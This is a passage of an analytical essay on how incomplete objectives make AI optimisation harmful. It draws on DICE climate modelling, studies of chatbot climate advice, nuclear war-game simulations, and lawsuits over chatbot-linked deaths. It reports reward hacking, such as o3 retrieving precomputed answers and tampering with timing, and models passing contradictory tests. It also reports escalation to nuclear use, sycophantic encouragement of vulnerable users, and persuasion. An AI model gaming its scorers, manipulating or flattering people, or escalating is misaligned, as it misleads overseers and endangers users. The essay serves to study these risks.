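Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. No attribute can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The company can measure the first two reasonably well, so it has the system maximise their sum. Suppose the feed starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. At first the changes help, and the total reaches 20 when every attribute stands at 5. But the system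 can still increase the first two, so it continues until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14, lower than at the start. The company's own measure has risen throughout, from 6 to about 14, so the company sees no sign of a problem on its dashboard.

By the main theorem, for any level of welfare, however low, optimising the incomplete objective eventually takes welfare below that level if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every method of optimisation and every incomplete objective that rises with the attributes it mentions, provided that changing the world further and further in any direction eventually becomes impossible or takes welfare below the chosen level. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible worlds with at least that level of welfare must be compact.) Without this condition, the guarantee fails.

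In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth finds two weaknesses in this theorem. First, it shows only that welfare would collapse if some floor were low enough, and real floors may not be that low. If the feed had started with 3 of everything, the total would have risen from 12 to 14. Second, the theorem's condition rules out any measure of welfare that has a worst possible value, although optimisation can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

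Neth replaces the condition with one he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some feature missing from the objective is above its minimum today, and that every possible world where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually leave us worse off than doing nothing. The number of living people is such a feature. It can't go below zero, so the original theorem's idea of unlimited loss doesn't fit it very well, but nearly everyone would agree that a world with no people is worse than this one.

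The theory describes where optimisation ends up but not how soon, and it applies only to a system that pursues its objective all the way. The 2020 NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* recorded a concern about how far the paper's results apply to current systems. Still, some evidence suggests that the pattern occurs outside the theoretical model. Neth cites an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained language models against a simplified stand-in for human approval. As training continued, the stand-in score kept rising, while a better measure of quality rose and then fell.

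Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies. One is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute where it was, so that gains on the objective are real gains, but it must then avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other is for the human to revise the objective as the world changes, which works as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the human to react. This formalises Wiener's old condition. Neth prefers to stop the system whenever things start getting worse, which requires only that somebody notices and that the system can be switched off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on another approach, limiting how hard a system optimises.

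Some of these remedies are already in place when an AI can only give advice. It produces one plan at a time, and people can read the plan and change the question before anything happens. But the remedies work only if the reader can see which attribute the plan sacrifices.

### How much warming is best?

William Nordhaus's computer model DICE is a real example, from climate economics, of advice that follows an objective. It weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the economic damage from warming and searches for the path that gives the highest welfare over time. DICE is not an AI in the modern sense, but it is a pure adviser that has no feelings, controls nothing and outputs only numbers. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) note in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* that the United States and other governments have used it to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the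 damage that one more tonne of CO₂ does.

The solutions that Nordhaus's DICE model produces never include reducing the population, partly because its objective includes human welfare, but also because the model can't change population. Nordhaus took those figures from outside projections and let the model adjust only saving and emissions. A chatbot asked to fix the climate has no such list of permitted choices.

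Even with a humane objective and so few choices, the details make a big difference. Nordhaus's version put the best level of warming at 3.5°C by 2100, far above the 2°C limit that governments had agreed in Paris. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, kept the structure of the model and updated its contents one step at a time. With Nordhaus's own view of how to weigh future generations, the best level changed as follows:

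| Version of the model | Best warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.5°C |
| With newer climate science | just under 3°C |
| With newer estimates of economic damage | 2.2°C |
| With lower emissions of other greenhouse gases | 2.0°C |

The damage estimates made the largest difference in this table. In the original model, 3°C of warming would cost 2.1% of world income, compared with 6.7% in the newer estimate. Two other changes, allowing earlier removal of carbon from the air and limiting how fast emissions can fall, had little effect.

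Those corrections mostly concern facts. The next one concerns values. Economists give less weight to future money than to present money, at a yearly rate of

δ + η × g

where δ measures impatience about future well-being, η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people, and g is economic growth. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 1.45 for η. In a survey of 173 experts, the median answers were 0.5% and 1. If the economy grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's values give a rate of 4.4% and the experts' values give 2.5%. That may look like a small difference, but $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $13 today at the first rate and about $85 at the second. With the experts' median values, the best level of warming in the updated model fell to 1.4°C. The social cost of carbon was $39 a tonne in the original model, $82 in the updated model with Nordhaus's values, and $208 with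 the experts'.

In *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, Hänsel and colleagues found that the best level of warming ranges from 1.1 to 3.5°C, depending on the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions, so they didn't settle what the right target is. Barrage and Nordhaus report a significantly lower optimal temperature in their revision of the model.

Other researchers have changed the result by adding things that the objective left out. *The mortality cost of carbon* kept nearly all of the 2016 version of DICE, including its discount rates, but added the deaths that rising temperatures cause. With those deaths included, the best policy was to stop emitting altogether by 2050, instead of cutting emissions gradually from that year. GreenDICE, a version described in Skeptical Science's *Study: Accounting for value of nature reinforces Paris climate targets*,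 placed a value on nature for its own sake, and the best level of warming fell to about 1.5°C.

Anyone would recognize a plan to exterminate humanity as bad policy, but the 3.5°C figure came from DICE, a respected model, and looked reasonable to many readers. Only specialists could trace how much it depended on a few parameters. Because Nordhaus published the model, many other people were able to examine it and find what it left out. They couldn't check a similar recommendation this way if it came from a system whose objective nobody could inspect.

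### Scoring well at the wrong thing

A person wrote the objective in DICE. Most modern AI systems acquire theirs through training, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking.

The standard example is from 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and knock over the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

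That program was primitive and had no information about races, but language models have a great deal of information about what people want, and they do something similar. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. It also interfered with how the software measured time.

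METR found such behaviour in fewer than 1% of attempts on another, larger set of tasks. The rates probably differ partly because the model could see exactly how the research tasks were scored. So we can infer little about the rate on one set of tasks from the rate on another, and we can't use either to estimate how often a system would game a question about climate policy.

For a cleaner test, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a program could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed in 76% of its attempts on one version. Some models cheated much less when the prompt clearly told them to stop and report a faulty test.

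These failures occurred in software tasks, and nobody was hurt. They also required very little power, since the model's job in *ImpossibleBench* was to submit code, which a chatbot that can only reply with text could also do.

### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

Many people find the climate example silly because they think any system clever enough to design a deadly virus must also know that "fix the climate" doesn't mean "kill everyone". Mitchell's argument that intelligence comes as a package that includes common sense leads to much the same conclusion.

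The objection is right about what the system would know. Current chatbots already understand such requests in the ordinary way, and the plans they recommend are mostly conventional. A modern system is much less likely to misread a request than the god who granted King Midas's wish. A request in English also gives a language model far more information than an objective with k variables would, because the model was trained on a great deal of writing about why people want a stable climate. Russell published his point about unconstrained variables before such models existed, when it was natural to imagine a programmer typing in a formula.

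But a system can know what someone meant and not act on it. METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour in one of the tasks it had gamed was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislators intended, but he uses the loophole anyway because his clients pay him to reduce their tax. Similarly, what a trained system does depends on what its training rewarded.

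Understanding what people intend is still useful, because developers can try to reward a system for doing what they intend. Post-training attempts something like this by rewarding answers that people approve of. No reviewer would approve of a plan to kill everyone, so training pushes hard against such answers and makes the literal version of the climate example unlikely.

However, approval is also an incomplete objective, because reviewers can mark down only the faults they notice. A climate plan that leaves out deaths from heat, or gives almost no weight to the next century, may read just as well as a better one. Training for approval is therefore much less effective at preventing harms that reviewers would miss than harms they would have caught anyway.

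## What do AI systems recommend when they are asked?

If training for approval strongly discourages chatbots from proposing a plan to kill everyone, they should give conventional answers to questions about the climate. The answers that several groups of researchers have collected are conventional, sometimes too conventional. But language models have made drastic choices in other settings, especially in simulated nuclear crises, so an explanation has to account for both the conventional answers and the drastic choices.

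### Climate advice from 29 models

For *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), Peter, Simperl and Devlin of King's College London wrote 64 versions of a question by combining four adjectives, four nouns and four aims. In one version, they asked the model to describe, in a sentence, the best concrete action to resolve the climate crisis. They put every version to each of 29 language models 50 times and collected 92,800 answers.

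The researchers mainly wanted to know how post-training changes the advice. For eight families of models, they compared a base model, which has only been trained to continue human text, with two post-trained models, one of similar size and one larger. An AI model extracted the key terms from each answer. The researchers labelled a sample of these terms by hand, which gave them 48 topics, and used software to sort the rest.

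The large post-trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often than the base models did. The log-odds of a mention were 3.8 higher, so the odds (the chance that the topic appears divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 45 times as high. Peter and colleagues confuse odds with frequency when they describe the topic as almost 50 times more likely to appear. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 83%, roughly eight times as often.

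Post-training made models much less likely to give answers about political change or alternative economic systems. It also reduced their odds of mentioning nuclear energy to about a seventh of what they had been, although a separate group of newer commercial models mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing more often.

In one example, a base model recommended that everyone eat plants, and its post-trained version recommended solar and wind power. Another base model blamed economic growth and wrote that solving the economic system would solve the climate problem. Its post-trained version apparently took "concrete" to mean the building material, and recommended a durable, energy-efficient building of reinforced concrete to survive climate change.

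None of the 48 topics is about population, so reducing it is clearly not a common answer, even from base models. The nearest topic is degrowth, whose most frequent terms are about consuming less. Some models may still have suggested having fewer people, because the published list gives only three terms per topic, the clustering software looked for groups of at least 50 terms, and the researchers discarded the 2.5% of terms that fitted no topic. A plan that appeared once in ten thousand answers could easily be missing from the list, but if a million people asked the question, about a hundred of them would get that plan.

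The wording of the questions also favours safe answers. A model limited to one sentence can give little more than its main recommendation, and asking for the "best" action encourages it to give the most widely accepted one. Peter and colleagues used cheaper models, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, because sampling the most capable ones so many times would have cost too much.

The researchers tried to get bolder ideas from four of the commercial models by asking each for 15 ideas, telling it to make them bolder and more varied, and then repeating the original question. In the published example, the bolder list included a ban on diesel fleets and a zero-tolerance policy on methane, but the final answer went back to electrification, low-carbon materials and more efficient construction. Across all four models, this procedure made the answers somewhat more varied, but proposals for political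 and economic change remained rare.

### Cautious, and fairly green

Hamish van der Ven, of the University of British Columbia, and his students had already asked four older chatbots about the causes and consequences of nine environmental challenges and how to solve them. Their study appeared in *Environmental Research Letters* in 2025. He said in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that the answers were cautious, avoiding radical solutions and favouring measures such as wider use of sustainable technology and better public education. The chatbots were also far more likely to blame governments than businesses. According to Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, the four were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude-Instant and Claude 2, and the newer models among them were just as biased as the older ones.

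Whether the omissions amount to bias depends on what a good answer should include. Van der Ven lists dismantling colonialism and rethinking endless economic growth among the missing solutions, but many climate economists would leave those out too. His finding that the advice is incremental doesn't depend on who is right about this.

A model with strong environmental attitudes can give cautious advice. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a regular German survey that 2,552 people had answered in 2024. The survey separately scores how people feel and how they think about environmental problems. On both scores, 19 models were greener than the average German and four were less green. Most of the models were still within the ordinary range of human answers.

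The researchers also asked what it should cost to emit a tonne of CO₂. Most models gave prices between €50 and €200, well below the German Environment Agency's estimate of €300 in climate damage per tonne. So a model's answers can show more concern about the environment than the public's do and still include a carbon price that is too low by the agency's estimate.

In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score local climate policies on criteria such as health and the economy. The ranking based on its scores roughly agreed with one based on scores from students and a few academics. But the researchers chose the policies, much as Nordhaus chose the variables that DICE could adjust, so GPT-4 had no opportunity to propose anything drastic. The surveys above did not ask the models to invent a plan either.

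### When every option could hurt someone

MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking schemes, provides a harder test. In one dilemma, an AI runs a system for cooling the planet. Releasing reflective particles into the atmosphere immediately may prevent deaths in a heatwave, but early evidence suggests that it could disrupt the monsoon.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write marking schemes too, and compared them with the philosophers' schemes. For the cooling dilemma, DeepSeek V3.2 listed several considerations that the philosopher had left out, such as whether the effects might be irreversible and whether the AI could try a partial or regional release while people made emergency plans for farming. But unlike the philosopher's scheme, the model's didn't ask whether the AI had a duty to tell humans about the dilemma,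 which is a serious omission when the AI can change the weather.

The comparison covers only what each side thought an answer should consider, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek would release the particles. But it suggests that models can recognise many of the harms that matter in a case like this. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, marking schemes by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of what the philosophers had asked for. When the same model answered the dilemmas normally, it scored only 71%. For a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 86% and 54%.

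Zhu and Lazar attribute much of this difference to the philosophers' criteria being too specific. When they used AI models to rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, average scores rose by 18 percentage points. An AI model also did the scoring, which makes the exact figures less certain. But someone who asks for advice reads only the answer, so a consideration the answer leaves out doesn't help them, even if the model could have listed it.

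Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that language models have a stronger bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas than people do. In the trolley problem, this bias means letting the trolley kill five people. In the cooling dilemma, it would mean protecting the monsoon and letting the heatwave kill people. This is almost the opposite of the ruthless decisiveness in Thierry's climate example.

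### Nuclear weapons in simulated crises

Models behaved very differently in a war game described in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, including one game for each model against itself. The scenarios ranged from a dispute over resources to the threatened collapse of a regime.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game described these options in words but did not show their numerical rank. Occasionally, the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

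The models often used nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic weapons threaten an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
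| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Signalling includes alerts and military posturing, so the 95% figure does not measure how often they used the weapons.

All-out war was rare, and it is not entirely clear how often a model chose it. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. According to the main text, the accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by escalating a final warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other. But according to some of the footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. Even if the main text is right, GPT-5.2 had chosen a major nuclear attack in one of those games, and it described that attack as "strictly limited to military targets".

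Eight of the options involved some concession, and no model ever chose one of them, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all actions.

Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time in games without a deadline, but every time in games with one. A losing player on the last turn has little to gain from restraint if only the result of the game counts, whereas real leaders would have to live in what remained of their countries.

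Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of. The tournament also had only 21 games and three models, two of them well below the most capable systems now available. He calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but people might also be quicker to use nuclear weapons in a game than in office. All the players were models, so the tournament offers no direct comparison with people.

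Earlier studies found similar tendencies in simpler settings. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported that several language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. According to Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts that same year in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

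### Imitating text and optimising an outcome

A base model learns to predict the next word of human writing, so when asked how to fix the climate, it produces roughly what people tend to write in reply, mostly about solar panels, diets and politics. Its training data also includes plans to exterminate humanity, but mostly in thrillers and in warnings about AI. A search over all possible plans instead picks whichever plan scores best, however rarely anyone has recommended it.

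Most assistants are somewhere between these two cases. A common kind of post-training rewards answers that score well with reviewers and penalises the model for moving too far from the base model. If training balanced these two aims perfectly, the odds of giving answer A instead of answer B would change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × (score of A − score of B))

As in the measure of goal-directedness, β sets how strongly the system favours a high score. The model only imitates when β is zero, and its behaviour depends almost entirely on the scores when β is very large.

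Suppose a base model recommends exterminating humanity once for every million times it recommends solar power. Reviewers would give extermination a very low score, so post-training for approval would make it even rarer. Now suppose the score is instead the amount of carbon emissions a plan prevents, and extermination scores higher than solar power. If β times its advantage in score is 3.8, the same size as the shift towards renewable energy, the odds of extermination rise to only about 45 in a million, but if it is 20, they rise to nearly 500 to 1 in favour.

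The numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated than the formula. But the example shows why we can infer little about a stronger optimiser from the cautious answers of present chatbots. Their caution comes from the human text and the reviewers' judgements, and a system that gave more weight to some other score could lose it. Companies already train models on measurable results, such as whether a program passes its tests, as well as on reviewers' approval.

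The extra optimisation can happen outside the model. Somebody could ask a cautious chatbot for a million climate plans and have a simple program select the one with the lowest predicted emissions. If the chatbot proposed exterminating humanity in one answer per million on average, that plan would have about a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and the program might well select it. The chatbot itself would be unchanged, and neither it nor the program would need any power beyond producing text.

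Imitation also helps to explain why the same model can give timid answers in one setting and aggressive ones in another. Writing about nuclear strategy contains many threats and warnings against looking weak, and a model playing an embattled leader may reproduce them. It may also treat the war game as fiction. The games don't let us distinguish these explanations from a more general willingness to do anything to win.

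Much smaller changes in framing can also affect advice. Kunkel and colleagues found that the environmental attitudes models expressed shifted towards those they associated with the user, so a user who says she is a chief financial officer may get a different answer from one who says she is an environmental campaigner. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Andrew Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. We should therefore be careful about treating a model's reply to one neutral question as its general recommendation.

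None of these climate studies gave a model a single number to minimise, a deadline and a set of drastic options. Doing so would test the climate example more closely, and the nuclear games suggest that the answers could be more worrying.

### The harm in timid advice

Cautious advice can be harmful when a problem needs faster action. Van der Ven argues that the measures chatbots recommend are much too slow for the time left to avert environmental crises. A simple calculation gives this some support. If global emissions fell steadily to zero over fifty years instead of thirty, the world would emit about 375 billion more tonnes of CO₂. By the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of warming per tonne, that would add roughly 0.17°C.

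Chatbot advice would account for only a small part of any such delay, if it had an effect at all, but it can change a particular decision. Suppose a city is considering an insulation scheme that would prevent emissions at a cost of €250 a tonne. The scheme is worthwhile if a tonne of CO₂ does €300 of damage, as the German agency estimates. But if the city's adviser asks a model for a carbon price and gets €100, the scheme will look too expensive.

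Simply making models bolder or more varied would not solve the problem. Peter and colleagues point out that post-training also removes toxic and inaccurate answers, some of which could return with greater variety. They found that ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, kept more of the base models' range, but they did not test whether its advice was better.

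## Can advice do harm when people are free to ignore it?

Nobody has to follow advice from a system that can only produce text. A city that asks a model for a carbon price, for example, can ignore the answer. This is a large part of why Thierry found advisers less worrying than machines that make decisions. But people can reject bad advice only if they notice it is bad. Some people are too ill to judge it, and a few want help with something harmful.

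Words can lead to harm in at least four ways. A person may follow wrong advice in good faith, or a skilled persuader may convince them to support something harmful. Words may also encourage someone already at risk, or teach someone who means harm how to do it. A person carries out the act in every case, but the cases differ in what the system contributes and whether it needs a goal.

### Wrong advice followed in good faith

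In August 2025, doctors at the University of Washington published the case of a 60-year-old man who had gone to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, which is poisoning from too much bromide. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* explains that the man was worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, for three months he used sodium bromide, bought online, instead of salt.

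Nobody disputes the diagnosis, but ChatGPT's role in the case is less certain because the doctors could not verify the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, which is a reasonable substitute for some purposes, such as cleaning, but poisonous in cooking. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised a newspaper headline for sensationalising a less dramatic medical article.

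The system contributed at most a bad suggestion, and the man poisoned himself while trying to improve his health. The system didn't need a goal for this to happen, since a misprint in a diet book could have led to the same poisoning.

In a lawsuit filed on 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with severe epilepsy, allege that OpenAI's model GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Wan had worried that the drug was affecting her speech in job interviews. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, said that the model is no longer available, and stressed that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical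 care. The allegations are unproven and contested, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes. People with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication, so the cause of death does not show whether the advice was responsible.

The New York Times reviewed Wan's chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. But she took those doubts back to the chatbot, which reassured her in some exchanges, according to the lawsuit and press reports. Being free to question advice doesn't protect people much if they ask the same adviser whether to worry.

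These cases don't show how often people act on a chatbot's suggestions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice.

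The researchers had no independent record of what people did, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So part of the higher figure may come from people's readiness to say yes, or from suggestions that were easy to follow. Giving the chatbot access to details about the user slightly raised the share who reported following its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Even when the suggested step was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, more than 60% of people said they had taken it. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that users misjudge how far they can rely on AI. I am less sure that the trial shows this. Nearly all of the advice was sound, and a second AI model blocked messages that looked harmful, so people weren't necessarily making a mistake by following the advice on important matters.

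However, the advice did not improve people's well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up.

A chatbot may still give better advice than people would get elsewhere. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared answers from language models with the top-voted advice on Reddit and ranked the models higher overall. GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, beat the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. But a model that gives better advice than strangers on the internet in most conversations can give dangerous advice in a few.

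### Persuasion

Persuading someone means choosing arguments that lead them to a belief or action picked in advance. Causing harm this way therefore requires a goal, although a person can supply it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

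All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

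| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't clearly help.

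The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

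Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In these experiments, the AI changed how people spent their own money without needing any authority to do so. None of this harmed anyone, and it is surely easier to change someone's mind about a British policy than to talk them into an atrocity. The participants had also agreed to read long messages from a stranger for pay, and the researchers told the AI what to argue for. But if training had given a system an objective that its users didn't share, it could use the same methods to pursue it, as long as people kept talking to it.

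### Noticing that something is wrong

After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they thought their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. An automated system did the fact-checking, and its errors may have weakened the correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

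People seem to notice bad reasoning. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was poor.

These results are compatible if people can judge an argument in front of them but can't easily check the facts behind it. The homeowner with the conservatory would probably reject contradictory instructions but accept a plausible specification for a beam that was too light. An engineer would reject both, so there may be no single rate at which users detect bad advice.

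### Encouraging someone already at risk

Some people can recognise that an idea is dangerous and be drawn to it anyway. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) described a young Belgian man who had become extremely anxious about the climate. He talked intensively for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot from the company Chai Research, and then took his own life.

The newspaper saw the chat logs, and The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) summarises them. The man came to believe that Eliza and AI could solve the climate crisis. He raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet, and when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot's replies encouraged him. His widow said that he would still be alive without the conversations. The logs are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't establish whether he would have lived without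 the conversations, because he was already in distress when they began and suicide rarely has a single cause.

The case resembles Thierry's example in that it involves an AI, a hope of saving the climate and a human death. But the man proposed the bargain, and nothing suggests that the system was working towards it. A language model can produce encouragement just by continuing a conversation in its current direction. Training a chatbot to keep people talking could make this worse. Chai's researchers described such training in March 2023, though nobody has shown that it affected this man's conversations.

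Causation is also disputed in the American lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that, to the extent anything can count as the cause, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. According to the Russian site Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*, OpenAI also says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times in nine months, that he bypassed its safeguards, and that he had a history of depression.

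A court in San Francisco is handling many of these cases together. It started with twelve, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight, five of them wrongful death claims. By June 2026 there were at least 18 related suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly argue that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, and they list suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice among the harms. No ruling reported in the news by the end of October decided whether ChatGPT caused a death.

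The court cases are still at an early stage. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge allowed a suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate to continue alongside a state case over his mother's death. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. He wrote that whether the model caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's.

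Four of the eight cases that The Volokh Conspiracy describes rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. People can break that law with words, so having no power to act is no defence. But the encouragement must be deliberate, and when a chatbot built to be agreeable agrees with someone in despair, it's hard to say who did anything deliberately. The reply can harm a vulnerable person whether or not anyone intended it.

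### Help for someone who means harm

When a user already intends to hurt somebody, an AI system can contribute information or a plan without having to persuade the user to act.

The clearest allegations of this kind concern a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Hindustan Times reports that the widow of one victim sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT enabled the attack and failed to detect the threat in the accused man's conversations. In another suit, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, saying they had too little evidence.

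In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting. The company argued that chatbots aren't liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026).

That argument is strongest when the facts are easy to find elsewhere. Telling an attacker when a building opens adds almost nothing to what a search engine would tell him. A plan that fits his circumstances and corrects his mistakes could add much more, even if every fact in it is public. To judge the system's contribution, we would have to know what he could have done without it, which is often hard to establish.

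### Does the human decision break the chain?

OpenAI's arguments draw on an old legal idea. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that when someone makes a free, deliberate and informed decision to cause harm, other people's earlier contributions usually no longer count as causes of that harm. If a shop sells a man a kitchen knife and he decides to stab someone, we blame the man. The idea also protects useful advice, because few advisers would dare to explain anything about medicines or power tools if they had to answer for everything that adults did with their words.

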